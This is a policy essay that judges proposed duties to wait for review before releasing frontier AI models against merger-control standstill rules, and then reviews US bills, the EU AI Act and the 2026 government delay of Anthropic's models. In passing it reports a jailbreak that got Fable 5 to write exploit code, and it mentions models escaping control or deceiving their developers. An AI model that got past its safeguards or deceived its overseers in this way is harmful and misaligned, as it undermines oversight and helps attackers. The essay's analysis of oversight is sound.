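# A Legal Duty to Wait for Review Before Releasing Frontier AI Models, Judged by the Record of Merger Control

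## What a merger standstill obligation is

Merger control is the part of competition law under which a public authority examines mergers and takeovers for harm to competition. More than 90 jurisdictions have some form of it, according to the OECD background note *Suspensory Effects of Merger Notifications and Gun Jumping* (2018). In most of them, companies planning a deal above a certain size must report it to the authority and may not carry it out until the authority agrees or a set period runs out. Lawyers call the duty to wait a standstill obligation, and they call a breach of either the reporting duty or the waiting duty gun-jumping.

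Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have been arguing since at least 2023 over whether developers of the most capable AI models should also have to submit a model for review, and perhaps wait, before releasing it. Merger law has required private companies to wait for decades (the US statute dates from 1976), so there is a record to examine.

### One deal from signing to closing

In an invented example, Halden, a large maker of refrigeration compressors, wants to buy Corvo, a smaller competitor. Both sell enough in Europe for the deal to fall under the EU Merger Regulation, the law under which the European Commission reviews large mergers. They start talks in January. Halden needs to know what it would be buying, so Corvo shares some information about its costs, contracts and research projects, a process called due diligence. Competition authorities accept this provided that the sensitive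 figures go to a small separate group, called a "clean team", and not to the Halden managers who set prices in competition with Corvo.

They sign a binding agreement in March, but Corvo still belongs to its old owners until the sale goes through. The contract obliges Corvo to run its business in the ordinary way until then, so that Halden does not pay for a company that has meanwhile sold its best factory. Halden then notifies the Commission, which publishes the names of the companies and their industry and begins its review.

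The companies wait for some weeks or months, on a timetable fixed by law. Corvo keeps setting its own prices and bidding against Halden. Halden may plan how to combine the businesses, including which computer systems to join up and which staff to keep, but may not start doing so. In July the Commission clears the deal, perhaps on condition that Halden sells a plant. Halden pays for the shares and takes them over only after this clearance, in a step called the closing.

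Halden could jump the gun at nearly every step. It could close without filing, or file and then close in May. Less obviously, the March contract might give Halden a veto over Corvo's everyday business decisions, or a Halden executive might begin approving Corvo's discounts in April, while Corvo is still formally independent. Halden might also buy 48% of the shares early, thinking a minority stake is harmless, even though the other shareholders are so scattered that 48% is enough to win every vote. The salmon farmer Marine Harvest made nearly the same mistake in 2012 when it bought 48.5% of a company called Morpol.

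### The duty to notify and the duty to wait

The EU Merger Regulation, formally *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004), sets out the duty to notify and the duty to wait in separate articles. Article 4(1) requires companies to notify a "concentration", meaning a merger or other lasting change of control, before they implement it. Article 7(1) forbids them to implement it before notification or "until it has been declared compatible with the common market", which in practice means until clearance.

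A company that closes a deal it never filed breaks both articles, because Article 7(1) also covers the time before notification, but a company that files properly and then takes control before clearance breaks only Article 7(1). The OECD explains that the Commission treats a failure to notify as a single event and early implementation as an infringement that continues until clearance, so the time limit for bringing a case runs differently for each. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, also lists them as two obligations.

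The US Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act combines the duties to file and to wait in one prohibition. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*, no one may acquire shares or assets above certain values until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired. The filings go to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and the period normally starts once both agencies have them. According to *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, the parties may usually close after 30 days unless the agencies issue a second request, a demand for more information that prolongs the wait.

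The two systems differ more in what ends the wait than in how they divide up the duties. In the EU, companies wait for a decision, and Article 10(6) treats the deal as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. In the US, they wait for a set period to expire and do not need an official's approval. An agency that wants to keep the deal from closing after that must ask a court for an injunction, and it can still sue later even if it did not object during the waiting period. An American company is free to close once the period expires but has no assurance that the merger is lawful, while a European company has something much closer to final approval if the Commission's deadline passes without a decision. Other countries use both approaches. In Japan, the parties may close after 30 days even if the authority is still working on the case, while in Brazil they must wait for its final decision.

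Gun-jumping takes two forms, matching the two duties. The first is carrying out a notifiable deal without notifying it. The OECD attributes this to oversight, mistakes about whether the rules apply, and sometimes intent. Essilor, a French lens maker, notified the Spanish authority of its purchase of the Singaporean company Polycore seven months late, explaining that it had miscalculated a market share. The authority accepted this explanation and fined it about €5,000. The second form is notifying a deal but starting to carry it out too soon. After Input/Output agreed to buy DigiCOURSE in 1998, DigiCOURSE's executives ran an Input/Output division during the waiting period.

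Merging companies that exchange prices or divide up customers before closing may also break the ordinary law against cartels. Some writers call this "substantive" gun-jumping, though it is a separate wrong from breaching the standstill obligation and has its own test. Proving a breach of the HSR Act requires no analysis of effects on competition. The American cartel rules continue to apply to the two companies until the merger closes, even if the waiting period ends earlier.

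The OECD thought gun-jumping was rare as a share of all mergers, but conceded that the number of unreported deals could only be guessed.

### What the waiting is for

The OECD says the purpose of a standstill obligation is to keep the merging parties independent until the authority has had a sufficient chance to review the deal. They continue to compete in the meantime. If the merger turns out to be harmful, the authority can block it or demand changes while the companies are still separate, instead of having to split up one that has already combined its factories and customer contracts. Waiting also protects confidential information, since no order can make Halden's sales managers forget Corvo's price list once they have read it.

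A standstill mostly delays harmless or useful mergers, because authorities everywhere approve the vast majority of mergers without conditions. Unclear rules about which mergers are covered also lead companies to pay for advice or file as a precaution, and officials then spend time on filings that do nothing for competition. Critics of standstill obligations object largely to these burdens, and some countries have chosen to review mergers after completion for the same reason.

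### Regimes in which filing does not stop the deal

A regime is "suspensory" if the duty to notify automatically triggers a standstill. Some regimes that require notification are not suspensory. When the OECD surveyed its members in 2018, companies in Italy had to notify but could then close straight away, although the authority could order them to wait if it opened an in-depth investigation and saw serious competition concerns. Mexico's authority had ten days from notification to order the parties not to proceed, and without such an order they were free to go ahead.

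Notification is voluntary in the UK, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a merger whether or not the companies have reported or completed it. There is no automatic standstill, but the CMA can order one for a particular deal. If a merger is complete, the CMA routinely issues an initial enforcement order, which halts further integration and unwinds any already carried out. If a merger is still pending, the CMA can forbid completion during the investigation. Companies that ignore these orders can be fined. In 2018 the CMA fined Electro Rent for giving up the lease on its only UK premises while under such an order, and the company appealed.

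A voluntary regime can also have standstills. But the authority can order one only after it notices the deal, and by then the companies may have taken steps that need undoing. Undoing a merger is usually awkward and expensive but possible. The OECD collected cases in which companies failed to notify a deal that then raised competition concerns, and the remedy was to sell off assets or dissolve the merger. Whether anyone could undo the release of an AI model depends a good deal on how the developer released it.

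### The AI terms

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with software to run it. During training, a program passes large amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter, to add a skill or change how the model responds.

The law has to settle whether a fine-tuned model is a new model, much as merger law has to settle when a larger shareholding becomes control. Under a draft statute by the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball, a person who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, is the developer of the resulting model. *The Frontier Act*, a bill from the US congresswoman Lori Trahan, counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning or other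 substantial modification by the developer.

Developers can make a model available in different ways. In what Ball's draft calls hosted inference, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests through a web page, an app or an API (a channel for requests from other programs). The developer can restrict, alter or switch off the service. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy, run and fine-tune the model, and no one can recall the copies. Ball also lists open-source release, which adds the code and training data under an open licence, and distribution on a device. A developer may also widen access in steps, beginning with a few selected users, which is called staged release.

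Before any of that, the developer has often used the model internally, for research or for writing software. Texts differ on whether this internal use counts as "deployment". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) distinguishes the two. According to that summary, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

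A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. This works as a description but makes a poor legal test, because the models it covers change as capabilities improve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research institute LawAI, considers what a statutory definition could use instead, including technical inputs, measured capabilities and the context in which a developer deploys the model.

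### Where AI proposals have looked for precedents

The many proposals for reviewing frontier models before release draw mostly on precedents outside competition law, usually the regulation of medicines. Carpenter (2024) examined licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration and found that it fits badly in several places. For example, the regulated product is hard to define, and the harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. *Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless describes a full approval scheme, in which the regulator sets requirements during training and the developer may deploy only after a positive decision. One of the main difficulties it lists is that firms might deploy without permission, which is the equivalent of gun-jumping in merger control.

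*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a duty that starts earlier, with companies notifying the government of planned frontier training runs. The duty could expand over time to require a risk assessment and eventually prior approval. The paper compares this with the treatment of nuclear power plants, high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes only that developers report qualifying models to a government database before public deployment, which would not in itself require them to wait.

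Two plans from AI companies come closer to a merger-style waiting period. According to Khan's provision-by-provision analysis in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would make evaluation before release mandatory but give the government no power to block the release. As in the American merger system, the developer could go ahead once the deadline passed. In December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

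The AI literature discusses competition law, but in other roles. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts antitrust among the "somewhat less promising" powers the US government already has over such models. An article in Lawfare treats competition law as an obstacle to a joint pause, because rival developers who agree to pause are formally competitors agreeing to limit output. No published proposal seems to be modeled on the gun-jumping rules, so anyone who wants to learn from them has to compare each element, from the threshold for filing to the penalty for acting before review ends.

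A developer can file a notification about a model much as Halden does about Corvo, and an authority can have a deadline for answering. The forbidden act is harder to match. In merger law it is a change of control over a company, and what counts as closing is roughly clear despite disputes over borderline cases. AI proposals still differ on which act should have to wait. Amodei's pause would apply to internal use, the approval scheme in *Certified Safe* to deployment, and the 2025 plan, in its strictest form, to training itself.

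## What laws and bills require before an AI model is released

No law in the United States or the European Union makes a developer wait for an official answer before releasing a frontier model. Existing laws there mostly require developers to publish or report something by the day of release. China comes closer, since companies complete a registration procedure before launching chatbots to the public. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, although the one most like merger review contains no express duty to wait.

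### The bills and where they stand

Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), in December 2024. It expired two weeks later when that Congress ended. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

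The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan. Its number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan released a revised text in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

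Two stronger proposals appeared within days of each other. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act but have not yet introduced it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared both with the revised FRONTIER Act and found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

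Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on another bill. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described a bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, apparently the same one, as a long way from a deal.

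None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that deadline. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The table compares the bills with enacted laws and with OpenAI's proposal of June 2026. "Wait" means a duty not to release a model until an authority answers or a period ends. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft have dashes for time limits and fines because Hashim and colleagues give none.

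| Measure | Duty to notify | Duty to wait | Length | Power to block | If the authority is late | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Public report by the day of release | No | None | No | Does not arise | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | No | None | Yes, including recall | Does not arise | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
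| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing, for public services | In practice | None in the measures | In practice | No rule | Suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Yes, with test results | Not expressly | 90 days from accepted notice | Yes | No rule | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a prohibited model |
| S. 2938 | Participation in a testing programme | Until in compliance | None | Only for non-compliance | No rule | At least $1 million a day |
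| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Company registration; public report by the day of release | Only under an emergency order | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, to obtain approval | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| SAFE AI draft | Testing by government evaluators | Yes, for testing | – | Yes | – | – |
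| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, for evaluation | Until evaluation or the deadline | Fixed deadline | No | Release may go ahead | Liability for severe harm |

### Laws already enacted

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to read the report before the release, and the developer doesn't have to wait after publishing it.

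New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without waiting for an agency to clear the model, so even this version had no standstill. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's less strict law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

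The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute. The original FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules of this kind on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that frontier regulation should centre on having developers implement and publish safety frameworks, their own written procedures for managing severe risks. This duty applies to the company in general, and the company still decides when to release a model. California may soon go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that the state had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

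The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", but not to wait for a reply before release, whereas EU merger law forbids closing a deal before clearance. Under Article 52, the notice is due within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of the developer learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, they can notify the Commission during training, which is much earlier relative to release than a merger filing is relative to closing. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also prepare a safety report on each such model and normally give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release.

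After a model is released, the Commission can request that its developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. A recall can work for a model that the developer hosts, but it can achieve very little once the weights are published. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells certain high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, but that procedure applies to systems with a particular use, not to general-purpose models as such.

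Article 17 of China's August 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The article sets no waiting period, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China examines the service, and companies treat its registration as permission they need before a public launch. This practice is probably the nearest thing to a standstill for AI models anywhere. It has a different aim from the American bills, because the assessment deals largely with what a chatbot might tell the public, including political content. The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses internally and never offers to the public in China.

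### S. 5616: notice and a 90-day review

Romney's bill, S. 5616, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a procedure similar to merger review. Under section 8(d), anyone seeking to deploy a covered model must test it using an evaluation the office has designed and send the office a written notice with the results. Under section 5(d), the office may then open a review, which it must complete within 90 days of accepting the notice. Section 5(e) allows it to prohibit deployment if it finds the developer has not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The office must notify the developer within five days of finishing the review.

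The ban in section 9(a) is narrower than this procedure suggests. It covers only a model that "has been prohibited from deployment by the Under Secretary", the official in charge of the office. Suppose a developer runs the evaluation required by section 8(d), files the required notice on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. If the office has not yet prohibited the model, the release breaches neither section 8(d) nor section 9(a). By contrast, a company that closed a merger the day after notifying it would breach Article 7(1) of the EU Merger Regulation.

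The bill could also be read as requiring developers to wait. Section 5(d) is headed "Pre-Deployment review", and such a review makes little sense if the developer can deploy the day after filing. The drafters probably assumed that developers would wait. Section 8(e) also lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for the section 8 requirements by regulation, and a rule requiring notice at least 90 days before deployment would amount to a standstill in most cases. Still, the penalties are a reason not to infer a duty to wait from a heading. Violating any provision of the act carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and courts are usually reluctant to impose penalties that large for breaching a duty the legislature did not write down. The prison term of up to ten years applies only to someone who knowingly deploys a model after the office has prohibited it.

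The gap matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights than when it only hosts the model. If the office prohibits a hosted model 80 days after its launch, the developer presumably has to switch it off, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access. A developer that published the weights on the first day cannot undo the release, and it broke no prohibition when it published them. The bill expressly counts open-source release as deployment, but it gives the office no sure way to act before the weights are published.

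The office also does not have to review the model. Under section 5(d), it "may initiate" a review, and it must report results only if it does. A developer that chose to wait might therefore hear nothing for 90 days and not know whether a review had begun. The 90 days start when the office accepts the notice, but the bill does not define acceptance.

S. 5616 also lacks a rule like the EU Merger Regulation's, under which a missed deadline counts as approval, so it leaves open whether the office could still prohibit a model on day 120. When a statute sets no consequence for missing a deadline, American courts usually let the agency act late, as the Supreme Court did in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). A late prohibition might well stand, and a developer could then lose a product it had been selling for months.

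All of these problems can be fixed. A sentence forbidding deployment until the office clears the model or 90 days pass, whichever comes first, would supply both the waiting period and the rule for when it lapses. Anyone reviving the bill would also have to decide whether it still covers enough risks. Section 5(c) forbids the office to require testing for any risk beyond the five listed, which excludes the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

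### S. 2938: a bar on deployment with no clock

Section 4(b) of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless they comply with section 4(a). Romney's bill has no such prohibition. Section 4(a) requires developers to participate in a new evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and to supply what the Secretary of Energy needs to run it. The Secretary can request the code, training data and weights.

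The bill does not define participation, so it is hard to tell how long this requirement would delay a release. On a lenient reading, a developer that has enrolled and answered every request may release its model the next day, even if the tests are unfinished. On a stricter reading, the Department decides what participation involves, and a developer remains out of compliance until the testers are done. The stricter reading creates a standstill with no deadline, which EU and US merger law both avoid by limiting how long the authority has to review a deal.

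The developer must take part in the programme's testing. The programme gives the developer a formal report identifying risks and safety measures, and develops recommendations on containing those risks. A bad test result would not in itself prevent a release, because no provision allows the Department to refuse one on that ground.

This makes more sense given the bill's stated purpose, which is to provide Congress with evidence for later regulation. The Secretary would have 360 days to submit a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deploying a model without participating would make every frontier developer supply data. It is a poor way to hold back a dangerous model, because that would require a standard for the tests and an official with authority to act on the results.

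The timetable also has a flaw. The Department has 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, but the ban on deployment takes effect immediately. Read literally, the text would leave developers unable to comply until the programme existed. The ban might even apply to models already on sale, because "deploy" includes providing access. This is surely an oversight, but developers could face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

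### The FRONTIER Act: temporary orders

By default, the original FRONTIER Act lets developers release models without asking permission. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy, much as in California. Large developers also need a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The registration identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, but contains no information about particular models. To register, a developer only has to file and pay a fee. The registration lasts a year, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day.

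Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk" could impose anything like a wait. The threshold for catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The developer then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the application. A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make the written finding and issue a final order while the provisional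 order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 May, it would lapse by 15 June. A final order issued on 10 June would run until 8 September. If the Secretary did not issue a final order by 15 June, the developer could release the model, and the Secretary could issue a second provisional order against the same conduct only if the facts were materially different.

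In merger control, a standstill begins automatically once a deal meets the filing threshold, even if no official suspects a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must have a reason to act before any wait begins, and must act again within 45 days and every 90 days after that to keep it going. The nearest merger equivalent is the British system of standstills by order, but the CMA issues those orders routinely for completed mergers, whereas findings of imminent catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act are not expected to be routine.

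The Secretary would also need to know about the danger in time, and the public report may arrive only on the day of release. Better information could come from the independent verification organisations, private assessors that the government would license and the largest developers would have to hire. They would report at least every six months, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Large developers would submit summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. Neither timetable depends on release dates, so a model could go from its last training run to public release between reports. An assessor that noticed a dangerous new capability would have to send a supplementary report within seven days, which might be soon enough if it had access to the model by then.

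Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The penalty for violating it would be up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for most other violations of the bill. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This clause protects developers from improvised restrictions, but a badly timed lapse could leave the government with no other legal basis for acting on the same danger.

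The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with the state laws and found that it covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, and that its definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill moved closer to the state laws on both points by applying its basic duties to frontier developers of any revenue and including deception in the definition.

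Trahan's November revision goes further in that direction. It makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, and it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without people directing the work. Hashim and colleagues still consider it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

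### Approval and testing before release: the MONITOR and SAFE proposals

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, as clearance does in merger control. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would carry out the assessments, as under the revised FRONTIER Act.

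S. 5616 left open whether a developer may release a model if the regulator does not respond. Under a duty to obtain approval, it may not. This makes the lapse rule more important. If the regulator has no deadline, or can miss it without consequence, an understaffed office can keep a model off the market without ever deciding that it is dangerous. Treating the model as approved once the deadline passes, as European merger law does with mergers, would guard against this. It is less clear whether legislators would accept that rule for a model that nobody had finished testing, because its release could be irreversible.

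The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) came out about two weeks before the draft. Hashim and colleagues rate the draft the strongest of the three.

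Unlike the other bills, the SAFE AI draft requires testing before internal deployment as well as before release. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both define deployment as release, sale or access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use an untested model in its own research indefinitely. The original FRONTIER Act required reports on internal use but restricted it only by emergency order. The SAFE AI draft's earlier review probably explains why its sponsors want evaluators on the premises, since an outside office could easily miss the day a company's own engineers begin using a model. Evaluators already in the building could also start testing before training ends, which might shorten the wait afterwards.

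The draft would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Merger authorities have no comparable power, since they examine one deal at a time and do not control how quickly a company may grow.

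Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the act would work more like the FRONTIER Act, with intervention in individual cases and no general duty to wait.

### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require evaluation but include no power to block a release, which makes it closer to the American merger rule than any of these bills is. Developers could proceed if the evaluator was late, which protects them from delay but puts only the evaluator under pressure to finish on time. Khan observes that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to test every frontier release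 on time. If it could test only half of them, developers could legally release the rest untested.

The blueprint relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from nothing. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might do the work faster and more independently itself. That seems right for now, because licensing competing assessors is a lot of work for about five customers, and each assessor would depend on those few companies for its income.

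American merger agencies can ask a court to stop a deal, and companies negotiate with that in mind. OpenAI's plan has no equivalent step, so a developer could release a model even after an evaluator concluded that it was dangerous. The developer would face legal liability only after severe harm occurred. Khan regards liability as what would give the plan's other obligations consequences, but notes that the plan states it only as a general principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

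Anthropic's framework of the same month goes further than OpenAI's plan by setting out several options for letting the government block a model over specified violations. Merger authorities, by contrast, block deals because of the harm they predict, even if the companies have done nothing wrong. An AI developer might follow every required procedure and still build a model too dangerous to release. Under such a power, the government could block that model only if the list of violations included the danger itself.

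In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft.

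## What happened when the US government delayed AI releases in 2026

While those bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration held up models from two companies in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had to withdraw two models three days after launching them, and OpenAI at first released its new model only to about 20 customers that officials had approved. These episodes are the closest the United States has come to making developers wait for a review, although nobody planned them as a test of such a rule.

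### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May 2026, President Trump declined to sign a draft executive order that would have asked developers to submit AI models up to 90 days before public release, and he cancelled an event with technology executives. According to PBS, he worried that the text might get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that the 90-day period would slow their products, and the signed order allows 30 days.

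Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency), which consult other bodies, including the institute in the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The three departments had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

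News reports, including one from S&P Global (2026), usually describe the window as up to 30 days before public release. But the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which carries the order's text, places it before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it at the same point. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's 30 days would run in September, and the order has no rule for October. The order also does not say what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases directly to the public, though presumably the window would then come before the public release.

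Most parts of a standstill obligation are missing. Developers may release a model during the review window, reviewers do not have to reach a decision, and no rule covers a review that runs late. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if covered models are defined too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This gives developers only narrow protection, because the clause limits what officials can do under section 3, while section 5 preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not rely on the clause in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one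 of those other laws.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

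At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg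 did four days later.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If so, the withdrawal took little away from attackers, who could have used another model.

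Anthropic's results need some caution because it was testing a complaint about its own product, but the government's public explanation was much less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He denied that it was based on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said CAISI carries out the department's risk assessments. He also said no other department had needed to approve the letter, S&P Global reported.

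The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his determination that "appropriate safeguards are in place". In a letter of 30 June, he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

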